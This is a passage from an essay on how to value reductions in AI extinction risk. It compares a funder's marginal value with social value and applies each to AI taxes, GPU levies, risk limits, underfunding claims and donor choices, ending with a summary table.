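Another participant suspected that Linch was asking two questions at once, how to spend the movement's roughly $50 billion and how much Linch would spend as the world's central planner. For scale, the participant guessed that Americans paid their banks about $10 billion a year in overdraft fees. A foundation might sensibly spend 3% to 5% of its endowment each year, which would be $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for the whole movement. That amount would not rise if the value at stake grew from one planet to a galaxy.

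Linch replied that the question was about the movement's money and that "fantasizing about being a central planner" didn't make much sense. This is consistent with calling the question decision-relevant, because a question about the movement's money concerns the funder's value, which the movement uses to decide which projects to study and fund. Linch dismissed only social value, which a planner would use to decide how much of the world's income to spend on safety.

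The standard argument that Linch cited is correct for someone who can keep raising money, but the movement would have run out of money long before a basis point of risk reduction cost $20 billion. A finance ministry is much closer to the planner's position. It can't decide for the whole world, but it can move money from private consumption to safety, so it would be wrong to dismiss the planner's question in its case.

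### Taxing or regulating AI developers

A regulator also needs to know the social value of reducing risk, even if it has no money to spend. Suppose releasing a new AI model would be worth $5 billion to the company and its customers but would raise the risk of extinction by one in a million. The added risk would cost people now alive $13 billion. If the company had to pay a $13 billion tax, it would cancel the release.

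A tenfold error could change this outcome, since the company would go ahead if the tax were $1.3 billion. It would also go ahead if the US government charged only for the $3.4 billion cost to Americans, even though the release would do more harm than good worldwide. At the funder's value of $100 million per basis point, the tax would be only $1 million, too little to stop the company, because that value reflects how cheaply philanthropists can reduce the risk rather than the harm the company does.

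According to Gilson, Jones thinks AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that its rivals will race whatever it does, so it may as well race too. Jones also suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, could pay for safety research. The government can set the rate from its safety budget if it only wants to raise money, but the rate should reflect the risk if the tax is also meant to slow the race. For example, if a million chips added one in a million to the risk of extinction, the right tax would be $13,000 per chip. A tax on chips is easy to collect, but it charges careful and reckless companies the same rate.

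A regulator could instead ban AI above some level of risk. Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest risk a benevolent planner would accept, assuming that AI raises economic growth to 30% a year and that any extinction would happen as soon as AI takes over. With a 3% discount rate, the limit is 0.28%. If the right limit were ten times higher, at 2.8%, a regulator who put the risk at 1% would allow the AI instead of forbidding it, but one who put the risk at 5% would still forbid it.

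Some rules have benefits that far exceed their costs. If a safety requirement costs companies $500 million and lowers the risk by one in a million, the requirement is worth $13 billion to people now alive. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the requirement would still be worth more than it costs.

### Persuading new donors

Campaigners often use social value to argue that the world spends too little on safety. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) relies on Jones's paper to claim that the field needs over a thousand times as much money ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). The post gives the right level of US spending as 1% to 8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. The New York Times has also covered the research, according to *An economist asked, how much should we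 spend*, a notice from SIEPR, the Stanford economics institute where Jones is a senior fellow.

The argument that safety needs more money can hold even if the estimates are far off. A tenth of the lowest figure, $29 billion a year, would still be about 50 times what the main funders gave in 2025. But a donor wants to know what their own gift would achieve, and social value doesn't measure that. One commenter on Jones's argument pointed out that it uses a value of $10 million per life, about 2,000 times what GiveWell's recommended charities need to save one. By that standard, health charities are also worth far more than they cost. To persuade a donor to choose safety instead, a campaigner has to show that safety work saves more lives per dollar, or that the benefits to future people make it the better choice.

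Manifund's plan for winning over donors relies on comparisons of this kind. According to *What happened to impact markets*, the calculations Manifund publishes may start by comparing grantmaking funds rather than individual charities. A donor choosing between two safety funds needs to know which reduces risk more per dollar. If one fund is three times as good as the other, making the same tenfold error in both estimates wouldn't change the choice, but a tenfold error in only one could lead the donor to choose the worse fund.

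### Matching each value to its decisions

The table gives the value of the running example under each definition. The ideal market price covers a wide range because it depends on how many teams could do the work. The range shown assumes that only people now alive can pay.

| Definition | Value of the project | Decisions it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's value, at $100 million per basis point | $1 million | Ranking safety grants, setting retrospective payments, spending now or later, choosing between research and donating |
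| Ideal market price | $1 million to $13 billion | None of these directly |
| Value compared with health charities, at $5,000 per life | $40 million | Dividing donations between safety and health, if only people now alive count |
| Social value to Americans now alive | $3.4 billion | A US safety budget or regulation that ignores foreigners |
| Social value to everyone now alive | $13 billion | Safety budgets shared between countries, taxes and rules for AI developers, arguments that the world spends too little |
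| Social value including future people, at a 0.01% discount rate | $1 trillion | Choosing between safety and other causes when safety is expensive, and setting public budgets if future people count equally |
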